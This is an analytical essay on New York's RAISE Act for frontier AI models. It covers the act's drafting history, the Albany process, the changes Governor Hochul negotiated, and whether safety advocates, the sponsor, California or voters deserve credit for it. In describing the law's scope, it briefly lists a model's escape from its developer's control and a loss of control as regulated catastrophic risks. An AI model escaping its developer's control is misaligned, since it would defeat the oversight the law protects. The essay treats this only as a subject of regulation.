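# New York's RAISE Act: what the state would have enacted without AI safety advocates

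## The RAISE Act, its makers and the counterfactual question

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the most powerful AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires these developers to publish a detailed plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level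 help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human meaningfully supervises, or a model's escape from its developer's control. After a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, the developer has 72 hours to report it to a new developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

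New York wrote these rules because Congress had not. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, told Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) that several states had stepped in after watching the federal government do nothing. He compared the 27 laws Congress passed in 2023 with New York's 774. Hochul gave the same reason in a statement when she signed the bill, quoted in Schwartz's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026). Federal politicians have put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into passing their own. Caitlin Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, noted that Congress was weighing a block on state AI laws just as New York's legislature passed the bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a light national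 standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, proposed suspending such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By that September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but unlikely to do it quickly.

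Credit for New York's RAISE Act is in dispute. Advocates who fear mass-casualty harm from AI campaigned for it, and a legislator who shares that fear sponsored it. The governor, who had other concerns, then had much of it rewritten to match a California statute. Any estimate of what New York would have enacted without the advocates, or without such a sponsor, has to start from the dates of what actually happened.

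### Timeline

Bores gave Tech Brew the dates of the early drafts. The Assembly bill's date comes from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, and the later legislative dates come from PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

- August 2024: Bores sends a first draft to the major AI developers and collects their edits.
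- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, that state's bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models.
- December 2024: Bores circulates a second draft.
- 5 March 2025: Bores introduces the Assembly bill, A6453.
- 27 March 2025: State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduces the Senate version, S6953.
- 3 and 9 June 2025: Gounardes amends the Senate bill.
- 12 June 2025: Both houses pass the bill.
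- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047.
- Mid-November 2025: The super PAC Leading the Future announces that Bores will be its first target.
- 9 December 2025: The legislature delivers the bill to Hochul, who in the same month proposes replacing its text with SB 53's.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the bill in return for agreed changes.
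- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs those changes into law.
- 10 November 2026: The new state office opens registration for large developers.
- 1 January 2027: The law takes effect, and large developers must have registered.

The state was still preparing to enforce the act in the last months before that date. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Attorney General Letitia James set up an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

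### The people and groups involved

Bores is a Democrat from Manhattan with a master's degree in computer science and almost a decade in the technology industry. He ran for Congress while the bill was pending and lost the 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, whom the New York State Assembly's *A06453* lists as a co-sponsor of the bill. Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, had earlier won passage of a law to protect children online despite heavy lobbying from social media companies. Hochul, also a Democrat, has been governor since 2021. Encode, an AI advocacy nonprofit, co-sponsored both California bills and campaigned for the RAISE Act.

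The bill's opponents included the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, which asked Hochul for a veto, and the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* traced more than $250,000 in lobbying contracts and over $100,000 in digital advertising to the Network in 2025, aimed at the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Leading the Future, which is separate from the Network, is a super PAC (a political group that may spend without limit but may not give to candidates) with more than $100 million from AI investors and executives.

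### How a bill becomes law in Albany

A New York bill needs the consent of a handful of people before it can reach a vote. The leaders of the Assembly and the Senate appoint the chairs and members of every standing committee, and the Levin Center (2021) traced their control over what reaches the floor to that power. Late in the session, the Senate's other committees stop meeting and the Rules Committee becomes the only route to a vote. News From The States described Rules meetings that almost never pass ten minutes and can end in thirteen seconds, because the real decisions are made elsewhere, in a closed group of senior Democrats. New York Focus' *Senate Democrats Lock Down as Secret Committee Comes to Light* (2024) credited that group with settling the fate of hundreds of bills a year. The Senate sent the RAISE Act to Rules and passed it 58 to 1 on a single day, and the Assembly passed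 it the same day. The lopsided vote is weaker evidence of senators' enthusiasm than it looks, since the leaders had to want the bill before anyone could vote on it.

Reinvent Albany's *The Bill Passed* explains that, by an old informal arrangement, the governor "calls up" passed bills in batches when she is ready for them and leaves the contentious ones until last. Once she receives a bill, she has ten days to act on it, not counting Sundays. The RAISE Act waited almost six months, and Hochul signed it on what City & State (2025) described as deadline day for nearly everything on her desk. Between the bill's passage in June and its signing in December, California enacted a statute that New York could copy.

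The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without her signature. She can also sign it in exchange for a chapter amendment, a second bill amending the first that the legislature agrees to pass. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives a hypothetical case in which legislators vote to cut a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but doesn't want to be seen vetoing it, so she signs it on the promise of a new bill that sets the limit at $12,000. The governor's staff negotiates these deals in private with the two legislative leaders and the sponsors. The promises are informal, although Reinvent Albany knew of no case in which anyone had broken one.

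The first bill remains law until the second is enacted. The June text of the RAISE Act was to take effect ninety days after signing, on 19 March 2026, but Hochul did not sign the replacement until 27 March. On a literal reading, the stricter June version was in force for eight days.

The governor has a strong bargaining position because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and Kinniburgh (2025) called overrides unheard of in Albany. Hochul vetoed 140 of the 856 bills that passed in 2025 and renegotiated another 88, according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). Rewrites are therefore ordinary in New York, and Hochul's demand for one on the RAISE Act proves little about her reasons.

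### Safety-motivated people and three baselines

A person counts as safety-motivated if their main motive is to prevent mass-casualty harm from AI or loss of control over it. Someone who supports the same bill to protect consumers, workers, privacy or children does not count, however useful their support. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, illustrates the difference. When The Tech Oversight Project (2025) praised Bores's RAISE Act, it listed dangerous chatbots and the deaths of young people among the harms at stake, though the bill barely addresses them.

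The word "main" makes some people hard to classify. Bores has also sponsored bills on deepfakes and data transparency, and Gounardes became known for his work on children's safety. Yet in July 2025, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), the two said that the time to regulate AI "to prevent catastrophe is now" and gave that as the reason for their bill. A press release is weaker evidence of their motives than a private draft would be, because it contains what politicians want the public to hear, but it does show which motive they chose to put first.

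A counterfactual is what would have happened if one specified factor had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. That factor is hard to choose here because "without AI safety advocates" can mean at least three different histories, which need separate names.

- Baseline 1, without the groups: Encode and the other advocacy organisations are absent, but Bores keeps his own concern about catastrophic risk.
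- Baseline 2, without safety-motivated drafters in New York: neither the groups nor a sponsor with that concern is present in the state. California is unchanged, so SB 53 still becomes law.
- Baseline 3, without safety-motivated drafters in any state: as in baseline 2, and California's SB 1047 and SB 53 lose their safety-motivated authors too.

If Bores would have written and passed much the same bill alone, baseline 1 differs little from what happened. Even then, Hochul could have had no bill to sign in December 2025 under baseline 2, unless another legislator had gotten one passed. Baseline 3 matters because much of the final text came from California. If safety advocates also wrote that text, they influenced New York's law through California as well as directly. Baseline 1 assumes that Bores's concern was his own, but the groups or their ideas may have helped form it.

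### Measuring a difference that nobody observed

The usual measure takes the chance of an outcome with the factor present, subtracts the chance without it, and multiplies by how much the outcome matters:

contribution = (p₁ − p₀) × V

Here p₁ is the chance of the outcome with the factor, p₀ is the chance without it, and V is the value of the outcome. V is a judgment about the law itself, so it is negative for anyone who thinks the RAISE Act does harm.

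If a hypothetical law is worth 10 points for each year in force and Congress will replace it after ten years, V is 100. A campaign that raises the chance of passage from 30% to 80% contributes (0.8 − 0.3) × 100 = 50 points, though campaigners would be tempted to claim all 100.

Now suppose the legislature was certain to pass the same law a year later without the campaign. The campaign gives the state ten years of the law instead of nine, and so contributes 10 points. If there was a 40% chance that the state would have passed the law a year later and a 60% chance that it never would have, a campaign that secured the law contributed 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 64 points. If the state had been certain to pass a weaker law on the same date, worth 7 points a year, the campaign would have contributed 30 points.

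Suppose two groups each campaigned for the RAISE Act, and either campaign alone would have raised the bill's chance of passing from 30% to 80%. Removing just one group would leave the chance at 80%, so each would appear to have had no effect, even though removing both would lower it by 50 percentage points. The baselines therefore remove all the groups together rather than Encode alone.

The other complication is that we know New York enacted the law, so the relevant figure is the probability that the campaign was necessary, given that the bill passed. In the first example, that is (0.8 − 0.3) ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, assuming the campaign could only have helped. This is higher than the 50-point gap because it excludes cases in which the bill failed despite the campaign. Nearly all the difficulty in either calculation is in estimating p₀, the chance of passage without the campaign, which nobody observed.

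### What the evidence can bear

In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" (*Stanford Social Innovation Review*, 2011), the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared evaluating a campaign to foreign intelligence work. Evaluators, like intelligence analysts, read official papers they know are incomplete, talk to insiders they only half trust, and sometimes learn as much from a lie as from the truth. Teles and Schmitt also held that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. An evaluator of the RAISE Act campaign would have statutes, drafts, testimony and evidence from other states, each of which is misleading in a different way.

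Shared text is the firmest of these kinds of evidence, since anyone can compare two statutes. S. 8828 repeals the article that the legislature passed in June and replaces it with a new one, much of which follows SB 53. Matching words show where the wording came from, but not why a governor wanted it. She may borrow a text because companies already comply with it, regardless of the fears that led others to write it. Text comparison therefore tends to give too much credit to drafters and too little to people who got the bill a vote or got a clause removed, since a deletion leaves no text to match.

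Dated drafts establish the order of events, but an earlier date shows only that one event could have caused another. Bores cannot have taken his August 2024 draft from SB 53, which Newsom signed thirteen months later. But only Bores's word supports that August date. The earliest outside confirmation of a draft is a January 2025 article from MIT Technology Review, whose reporter had seen an unpublished version. Government Technology reprinted the article as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. Bores may also misremember dates. He recalls amending the bill in May and again in June, while the Senate's record has only the two June amendments, though the Assembly's copy may have been amended first.

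Participants know the most about how the bill became law, but they also have the most to gain from how the story is told. Teles and Schmitt warn that "all advocates have profound incentives to overstate their own importance", and donors reward them for it. Bores was running for Congress when he gave the Tech Brew interview, so he had good reason to present the bill as his own work and the opposition as fierce. Hochul, by contrast, had an incentive to present her changes as a sensible correction. Her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), faulted the bill for lacking "adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, attribute the softening to pressure from technology companies. Both explanations can be true. Testimony deserves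 most weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when an advocate concedes that the sponsor would have acted anyway.

What states without the factor did comes closest to showing p₀ directly. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws, California, New York and Illinois, and Bores mentioned similar efforts in Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado. With so few cases, a difference between states could be due to luck. Teles and Schmitt compare two large American campaigns of similar design, for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Congress passed health care reform in 2010 but did not pass the cap, and they allow that the difference may have been mostly "dumb luck". The states also influence one another, because advocates work across state lines and legislators copy each other's bills. Illinois acted after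 California and New York had, so its law cannot show what a state would do if safety advocates had never written anything to copy.

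## Four answers to the question of who made the law

People who fought over the RAISE Act credit or blame four different causes for it: the AI safety movement, Alex Bores, California and the voters of New York. They also mean different things by "the law". Some mean the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. Others mean the text Hochul and the legislature agreed on that December, or simply the fact that New York now regulates frontier models.

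### The safety movement

Encode lists the act among its recent wins and says it "helped pass" the law. It claims a larger role in California's SB 53, which it says it "formally sponsored and helped pass". Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Encode's founder Sneha Revanur in May 2026 for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counted both laws among the group's major victories.

The first argument for crediting the safety movement is that few others would have asked for such a law. Parents and workers already have grievances about chatbots and workplace surveillance, and organisations to press them. Nobody has yet lost a relative to a pathogen that an AI model helped design, so only people who fear that danger in advance will lobby against it. Most of them belong to the safety movement or have read its arguments. Without them, the legislature would spend its time on the harms that constituents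 complain about.

Advocates can also claim credit for other people's support. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that coalition-building is one of the main ways Encode measures its counterfactual impact. Her example was the fight against a federal block on state AI laws, which united conservatives, Nashville singers and mothers whose children had died after using AI companions. She doubted that all of them would have found one another without coordination.

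Revanur was more modest about New York. She praised the leadership of Bores and Gounardes, and said that California's example had made Encode's job easier there. She added that California lets outside organisations co-sponsor a bill and join the negotiations over its details, a role they seldom get in other states. Coming from an advocate, these concessions suggest that the strongest argument for Encode's influence on New York's text may rest on its role in California.

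She said that requiring companies to publish safety plans changes little at first, because many already did so voluntarily. The "real win," in her view, is that New York and California are building regulators who could act quickly if powerful AI arrives within a few years and Congress has done nothing. In an emergency, a state with an office, a staff and a channel for incident reports can start work the same week instead of first having to pass a bill, find money and hire experts. New York's office can also write new transparency rules without going back to the legislature.

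This is an argument about V, the value of the law, and it leaves open how much any campaign raised the chance of passage. The value of the office is roughly a product of three quantities:

value of the office = q × c × B

Here q is the chance that the danger grows quickly while Congress does not act, c is the chance that the office can respond well, and B is the harm that a quick response would prevent. If q is 20%, c is 50% and B is 300 points, the office is worth 30 points even if the published plans are worth nothing. If c is 10%, the office is worth 6 points.

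So far c is hard to judge. Revanur conceded that states are short of expertise and lack the federal government's security practices for handling sensitive information from AI companies. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, noted that neither state's law tells officials how to analyse the reports they receive. New York has since added some capacity outside the office. In November 2026 it announced a centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Hochul has said the state could also require an AI "kill switch", as Spangler reported. So far this is only a remark, but it is the kind of step Revanur hopes a prepared state could take.

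Revanur also expects state laws to give the movement more leverage in Washington. If California had passed nothing, she said, Congress might have concluded that AI safety had no momentum and written a weak, perhaps voluntary, national standard. Now that California, New York and Illinois have laws, opponents of a federal block can refuse any deal that offers less.

Bores disputes one of her premises. He told Transformer that he wrote the bill because companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and were releasing models without public safety documents. If he is right, a duty to publish a plan and follow it is useful from the first day. The two accounts are compatible if some companies kept their promises and others did not. Revanur described Encode's usual method as taking something a couple of laboratories already do and making the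 whole industry do it.

Some of the movement's fiercest critics agree that it is powerful. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he called a $1 billion effort by billionaires in the effective altruism movement, according to Fortune (2025). Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many give priority to catastrophic risk from AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) named the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn as the safety movement's most influential donors. Sacks was talking about AI policy in general, so his claim is an opinion about the movement's reach, not evidence about votes in Albany. Still, a critic who believes it would expect New York to have done much less without the movement.

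### The sponsor

In Bores's account, the bill started with him and the draft he sent to the developers in August 2024. He had the training to write one. He told Tech Brew that his degree meant he "wasn't intimidated" by the subject, and that he had worked at a startup that used early versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

He also had the motive, and he didn't need a lobbyist to explain catastrophic risk to him. Before he introduced the bill, Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill* described his memo on it, which cites surveyed researchers' estimate of a 10% chance that AI could imperil humanity and calls that risk unacceptable when extinction is at stake. He wrote that the bill "just tries to reduce the chance" that AI "kills us all".

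The argument continues that legislators with technical expertise are harder to replace than advocacy groups. Albany has many such groups but very few legislators who can answer technical questions about frontier models, and only a legislator can introduce a bill. Bores made a similar case for sending him to Congress. He told Tech Brew that the candidates in his district would vote alike on most issues, but that a member with unusual expertise might introduce bills "that wouldn't have happened without them". If Encode had stayed away, Bores would still have had the support of the Tech Oversight Project and of the labour groups, startups, investors and prominent researchers who backed the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton.

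Leading the Future acted as though the sponsor mattered. Common Dreams reported that it singled out Bores and cited the RAISE Act as grounds for ending his political career. This is ambiguous evidence, since a super PAC may attack a replaceable legislator to frighten the others.

This account is weakest on where Bores's concern came from. His memo mentions the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in the development of the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation that also funds Encode, published that letter. Bores could have got his view from the movement's writing without meeting a single lobbyist. Removing the groups' lobbying in 2025 would therefore change the bill less than removing everything that they and their allies had published in the decade before.

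### California

The argument that California made the law is based on the act's text and on how it applies to companies. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that the final act often copies California's SB 53 directly, including most of the legislative findings and many of the main definitions. Hochul's opening offer was even closer, matching California's text nearly word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

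The copying matters more for whether New York gained anything than for who deserves credit. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, explained that copying another state's AI law adds less protection than copying its privacy law. When one state gives its residents privacy rights, people in other states get nothing until their own legislatures act. SB 53 regulates developers, and the large ones already have to comply with it in California. Making them publish the same safety plan under a second law protects nobody further, although it lets New York's attorney general punish violations. One person who had read Hochul's proposal saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto."

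That remark was about the December proposal. The sponsors then won some changes, and their press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), stressed what the final act adds to California's, including a dedicated office and a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting incidents. People who credit California can accept these additions and still call them marginal. But SB 53 relied on existing agencies, so if Revanur is right about state capacity, the dedicated office is New York's most valuable provision, and it was not copied from California.

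California may have shaped the June bill as well. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill as partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047, with more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. If so, Bores learned what to leave out from Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a year before Hochul drew on SB 53, which Newsom signed.

People who think California decided the outcome disagree about whether it helped. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed the act's alignment "largely with California's AI law" as a step away from a patchwork of rules. Its president, Julie Samuels, said this would help create a "de facto national standard", as Fox News reported. A person who had seen Hochul's proposal complained to Lapowsky that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and was turning into a ceiling. If that is right, California's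 law may have made New York's weaker. But without SB 53 to fall back on, Hochul might have vetoed the bill, so it is unclear whether California's law weakened or strengthened AI regulation in New York.

### The voters

The Tech Oversight Project (2025) credited parents who "spoke up" alongside the two sponsors and got the bill passed despite the industry's money. It helped organise a letter to Hochul from more than 150 New York parents and signed a coalition letter that compared AI with social media, which had gone unregulated for over a decade while it harmed young people. Transformer cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the legislation.

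On this account, many New York legislators already wanted to regulate AI, so the state would have passed something without Bores and Encode. Legislators had spent several years on consumer safety in AI, although lobbying had weakened some of their bills, according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Gounardes had beaten the social media companies once and told Transformer that he had seen no lobbying as intense since. Even Edward Ra, a Republican assemblymember who had not read the bill, said in an article reprinted by Government Technology that he had no general objection to mandatory safety plans. Micah Lasher, the co-sponsor who defeated Bores in the 2026 primary, also supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

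Public demand can explain why New York legislates on AI, but not why it legislated on mass-casualty risk. When Lapowsky asked Hochul's office about a bill on that risk, the spokesperson praised the state's laws "to protect children, families, and consumers". BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported in November 2026 that Hochul had since signed limits on children's use of AI chatbots. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the reporter who interviewed Ra that Bores's definition of harm overlooked workplace surveillance, injuries and the strain that data centres put on the power grid. A bill by someone who shared her priorities would probably not mention a model escaping from its developer.

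Revanur doubts that the public has settled views to represent, calling people's opinions on AI diverse and often ill-formed. She did not expect many people to vote on the issue for some time. Sacks goes further and says that the movement manufactured the public's distrust. If he is right, voters are not a separate cause of the law, because the movement created their demand for it. He would have to show, however, that money produced the distrust, since donors could equally have paid for groups that voiced a worry people already had.

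### Which history each account assumes

Each account leaves out a different person or group and asks what remains.

| Account | Who is missing from the imagined history | Baseline | What New York has then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety movement | The groups, or everyone who shares their fear | 1, or 3 in the broad version | No law on frontier models, or a much weaker one |
| The sponsor | The groups, and then Bores as well | 1 compared with 2 | Much the same bill without the groups, and none without Bores |
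| California | New York's safety-motivated drafters | 2 | SB 53 still binds the same large companies |
| The voters | Safety-motivated people everywhere | 3 | Some law on AI, perhaps a later one |

A hypothetical example illustrates how much of the dispute this settles. Suppose that, as of 2024, New York had an 80% chance of having a frontier-model law by 2027. Suppose the chance was 70% without Encode and its allies (baseline 1), 20% without Bores as well (baseline 2), and 5% without safety-motivated drafters in any state (baseline 3). Encode and its allies then added 10 percentage points, they and Bores together added 60, and everyone in New York and California who shared their fear added 75. Someone who says the movement made the law and someone who says Encode was replaceable can both accept all these figures. They disagree only about whether Bores counts as part of the movement.

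The case for crediting Bores is also mostly compatible with the case for crediting California. Without him, Hochul might not have had a bill on her desk in December 2025, while California supplied most of the words she put into it.

The same choice changes what the New York act is worth. Suppose a full set of frontier rules gives New Yorkers 10 points of protection a year. If SB 53 supplies 8, New York's law adds 2. Without SB 53, it would add all 10. People who call the act redundant are assuming that California's law is in place, an assumption that people who call the act a landmark may not share.

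Those who credit the voters would still disagree once the baseline is named. They would reject the 5% and say that New York was likely to act even under baseline 3. Their case depends partly on how one classifies Gounardes. If his main concern is protecting children and consumers, he remains under every baseline and might have sponsored an AI bill of his own. But his joint statement with Bores, which the New York State Senate published, also warned of bioweapons and devastating cyberattacks. If preventing those was his main motive, baseline 2 removes him along with Bores, leaving the voters without their most experienced legislator on technology.

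### The questions that divide them

Six questions of fact remain after the baselines are clear.

1. Who wrote the bill, and what did they build it from? The more of the wording, or of Bores's own alarm, that came from safety advocates, the less the groups look replaceable.
2. Why did the legislature pass it? Voters, the groups and a sponsor whom the leaders trusted could each have produced the same lopsided vote, and other AI bills in Albany may help to tell them apart.
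3. What did the sponsors keep when Hochul rewrote the bill, and why did she choose California's text? If they kept only trifles, New York did little more than copy. Her reasons bear on whether she would have signed anything had there been no California law to borrow.
4. Would SB 53 have existed without safety-motivated authors? If it would not, much of California's share of the credit passes to the movement.
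5. What did the super PAC's campaign against Bores change? Leading the Future chose him because of this bill, so any effect it had on Hochul or on public opinion belongs among the bill's consequences, including the unwelcome ones.
6. Would New York have passed a similar law later anyway? If so, Bores, Encode and California only brought it forward, perhaps in a stronger form.

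## Who wrote the bill and what it was built from

If Bores has his dates right, he was sending a draft of the RAISE Act to AI companies while SB 1047 was still pending in California. He based his bill on SB 1047 and the objections to it. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and joined the negotiations over its details, and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, reportedly also worked on the RAISE Act. The drafting history is therefore directly relevant to baseline 1, which assumes that Bores is present but the groups are absent.

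### When the drafting began

A supporter who raised money for Bores's congressional campaign wrote that Bores made AI safety his first priority after seeing Newsom veto SB 1047 in September 2024. But Bores dates his first draft to August 2024. In spring 2025 he told the podcaster Nathan Labenz, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, that drafts had been circulating since "probably July, August."

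Bores's version is the more likely one. He gave it to Labenz months before he announced for Congress, when he had less reason to make his record on AI look better. He also said that five or six major laboratories received the draft, and any of them could contradict him. His memory for dates is accurate where it can be checked. The May amendment that is missing from the Senate's record appears in Open States' *A 6453* (2025), which lists amendments to the Assembly's copy on 16 May and 9 June. The supporter may also be right, since a legislator can circulate a draft in August and decide only after the veto to use his influence to advance it.

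If Bores began in August, the veto did not prompt the RAISE Act, and he might have continued even if Newsom had signed SB 1047. He told Labenz that he began by studying the public debate over SB 1047 and accepted about 95% of the criticisms. Google, Meta and OpenAI had publicly opposed SB 1047 before it reached Newsom, so Bores probably learned what to leave out more from its critics than from the veto.

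Bores kept collecting edits after he published the bill in March 2025. He told Labenz that about as many people asked for more specific instructions as asked for fewer, which he took as a sign that the balance was about right. This is a weak test, since both groups could have wanted changes that would make the bill easier to evade. Outsiders cannot match any change to the company that wanted it without the marked-up drafts.

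### The sponsor and his reasons

Bores spent almost five years at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. He joined as a data scientist and rose to lead a large part of its government business. He later worked at two or so startups and won an open Assembly seat on the East Side of Manhattan in 2022. He told Labenz that in industry he had often tried to fix bad policy with technology, and that he ran for office to design the policy properly from the start.

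One of Bores's earlier laws stopped employers from claiming inventions that workers make in their own time, and he took its wording from a California rule nearly a decade old. He told Labenz that technology companies supported it because it matched a law they already followed and so required no extra work. He could not do the same for frontier models in 2024 because California had no such law. Instead, he revised a contested California bill.

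He explained his motives most fully in the memo that accompanied the bill in March 2025. There he warned of "massive cyber attacks, or even human extinction", according to Pluribus News. The 10% risk he called unacceptable came from a 2023 survey of leading AI researchers. Between a third and a half of them held that view, so it was not an average for the field. He also compared a safety plan for a frontier model to the rules the state already imposes on daycare centres.

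The memo is fairly strong evidence of what motivated him, because sponsors write memos to win votes and raising human extinction is not an obvious way to win them in Albany. A legislator who only wanted a popular AI bill would have written about children or jobs.

Bores's other explanation, given to Transformer, was that companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House. He had told Labenz nearly the reverse, that companies had largely committed to the bill's duties already and in many cases were meeting them, at least in spirit. The audience probably accounts for some of the difference. Labenz was asking whether the bill was too burdensome, so the natural answer was that companies already did most of what it required. Transformer was covering the fight over the governor's signature, when Bores needed to show that voluntary promises were not enough.

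Bores's comments on incentives fit both interviews. He told Labenz that a company two months behind its rivals might skip a test it had promised to run, and he compared this to cigarette and oil companies that knew their products did harm and publicly denied it. The memo describes the harm he feared, and the White House commitments are his reason for thinking that companies would not prevent it on their own. Neither explanation points to a consumer, labour or privacy motive, so Bores counts as safety-motivated for this bill, whatever his reasons for writing his others.

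Voters do not seem to have pushed Bores to act on AI. When Labenz asked whether constituents were demanding action, Bores said AI probably would not come near the top of a poll in his district, where people worried about the cost of living, public safety and schools. When he mentioned his background, people tended to say that they were frightened and glad someone was thinking about it. Politicians like to claim a popular mandate, so his admission that he lacked one on AI deserves some weight.

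Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute objected that the bill did not address harms that AI was already doing to workers and power grids. Bores conceded the point about scope, saying "We're not talking about any model that exists right now" in the article that Government Technology reprinted. According to the article, the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was at about a tenth of the bill's threshold. Bores argued that present harms belonged in other bills, several of which he was sponsoring, and made the same argument about algorithmic discrimination in the memo. He told Labenz that most of his colleagues' AI bills dealt with existing harms, and that he had chosen longer-term risks because few people were working on them.

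This answers the charge that Bores ignored present harms, but not the charge that catastrophic risk was the wrong use of a legislature's limited attention. Brennan could fairly say that other bills might have used the same floor time. The exchange also bears on baseline 2, because if Bores described his colleagues accurately, no one else in the Assembly was likely to write this bill. Bores had an interest in seeming irreplaceable, but Brennan had no such interest and wanted a bill about other things.

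Gounardes's part in the drafting is less clear. He introduced the Senate version three weeks after Bores introduced his own. When the Senate passed it, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asked parents whether they would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. A senator known for children's safety would be expected to promote a bill on mass-casualty harm this way, so the comparison is little evidence of who chose the clauses.

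### From SB 1047 to the passed bill

Bores described his bill as "simplified and streamlined" but aimed at the same problem as SB 1047. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, found that the March text used the same thresholds as SB 1047's final version: 10^26 computing operations and $100 million in computing costs. The bill's safety plan, outside audit and whistleblower protections also have counterparts in SB 1047.

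Bores made his largest cuts before publishing anything. He dropped SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved updates to the rules, and its public computing cluster, which would have supported AI projects for the common good. He also dropped the duty to be able to shut a model down completely, often known as a kill switch. Some critics had argued that this duty would hurt open-source developers, who cannot switch off a copy that someone else is running, although SB 1047 had an exemption for them. Bores removed the California bill's reference to an "advanced persistent threat" as well, but the March text, in the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still required protection against theft by "sophisticated actors", and he told Labenz that this meant foreign states.

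The table traces the main provisions from California's bill to the one New York's legislature approved. The January 2025 column describes the unpublished draft MIT Technology Review saw.

| Provision | SB 1047 | January 2025 draft | March 2025 | May 2025 | Passed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same | Same, plus smaller models distilled from such models | As in March | As in March |
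| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Before release, and before training for new entrants | As in March | Before release only |
| Outside audit | Yes | Yes | Every year | Every year | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Limits on release | Yes | Courts could halt unsafe development | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | As in March | Same ban, narrower definition of harm |
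| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model gains similar abilities at much lower cost. Bores told Labenz that he covered distilled models largely in response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, so he must have settled the distillation clause between the December draft and March. The clause would not have covered that first DeepSeek model, because the OpenAI model it reportedly learned from fell below the threshold, but Bores wanted to cover the next one.

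#### The May amendments

The May text, which the New York State Senate adopted on 3 June, changed the fines. In March the attorney general could seek up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for a repeat violation. In May these became flat caps of $10 million and $30 million. The two schemes give the same answer for a developer that has spent $200 million:

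0.05 × $200 million = $10 million

0.15 × $200 million = $30 million

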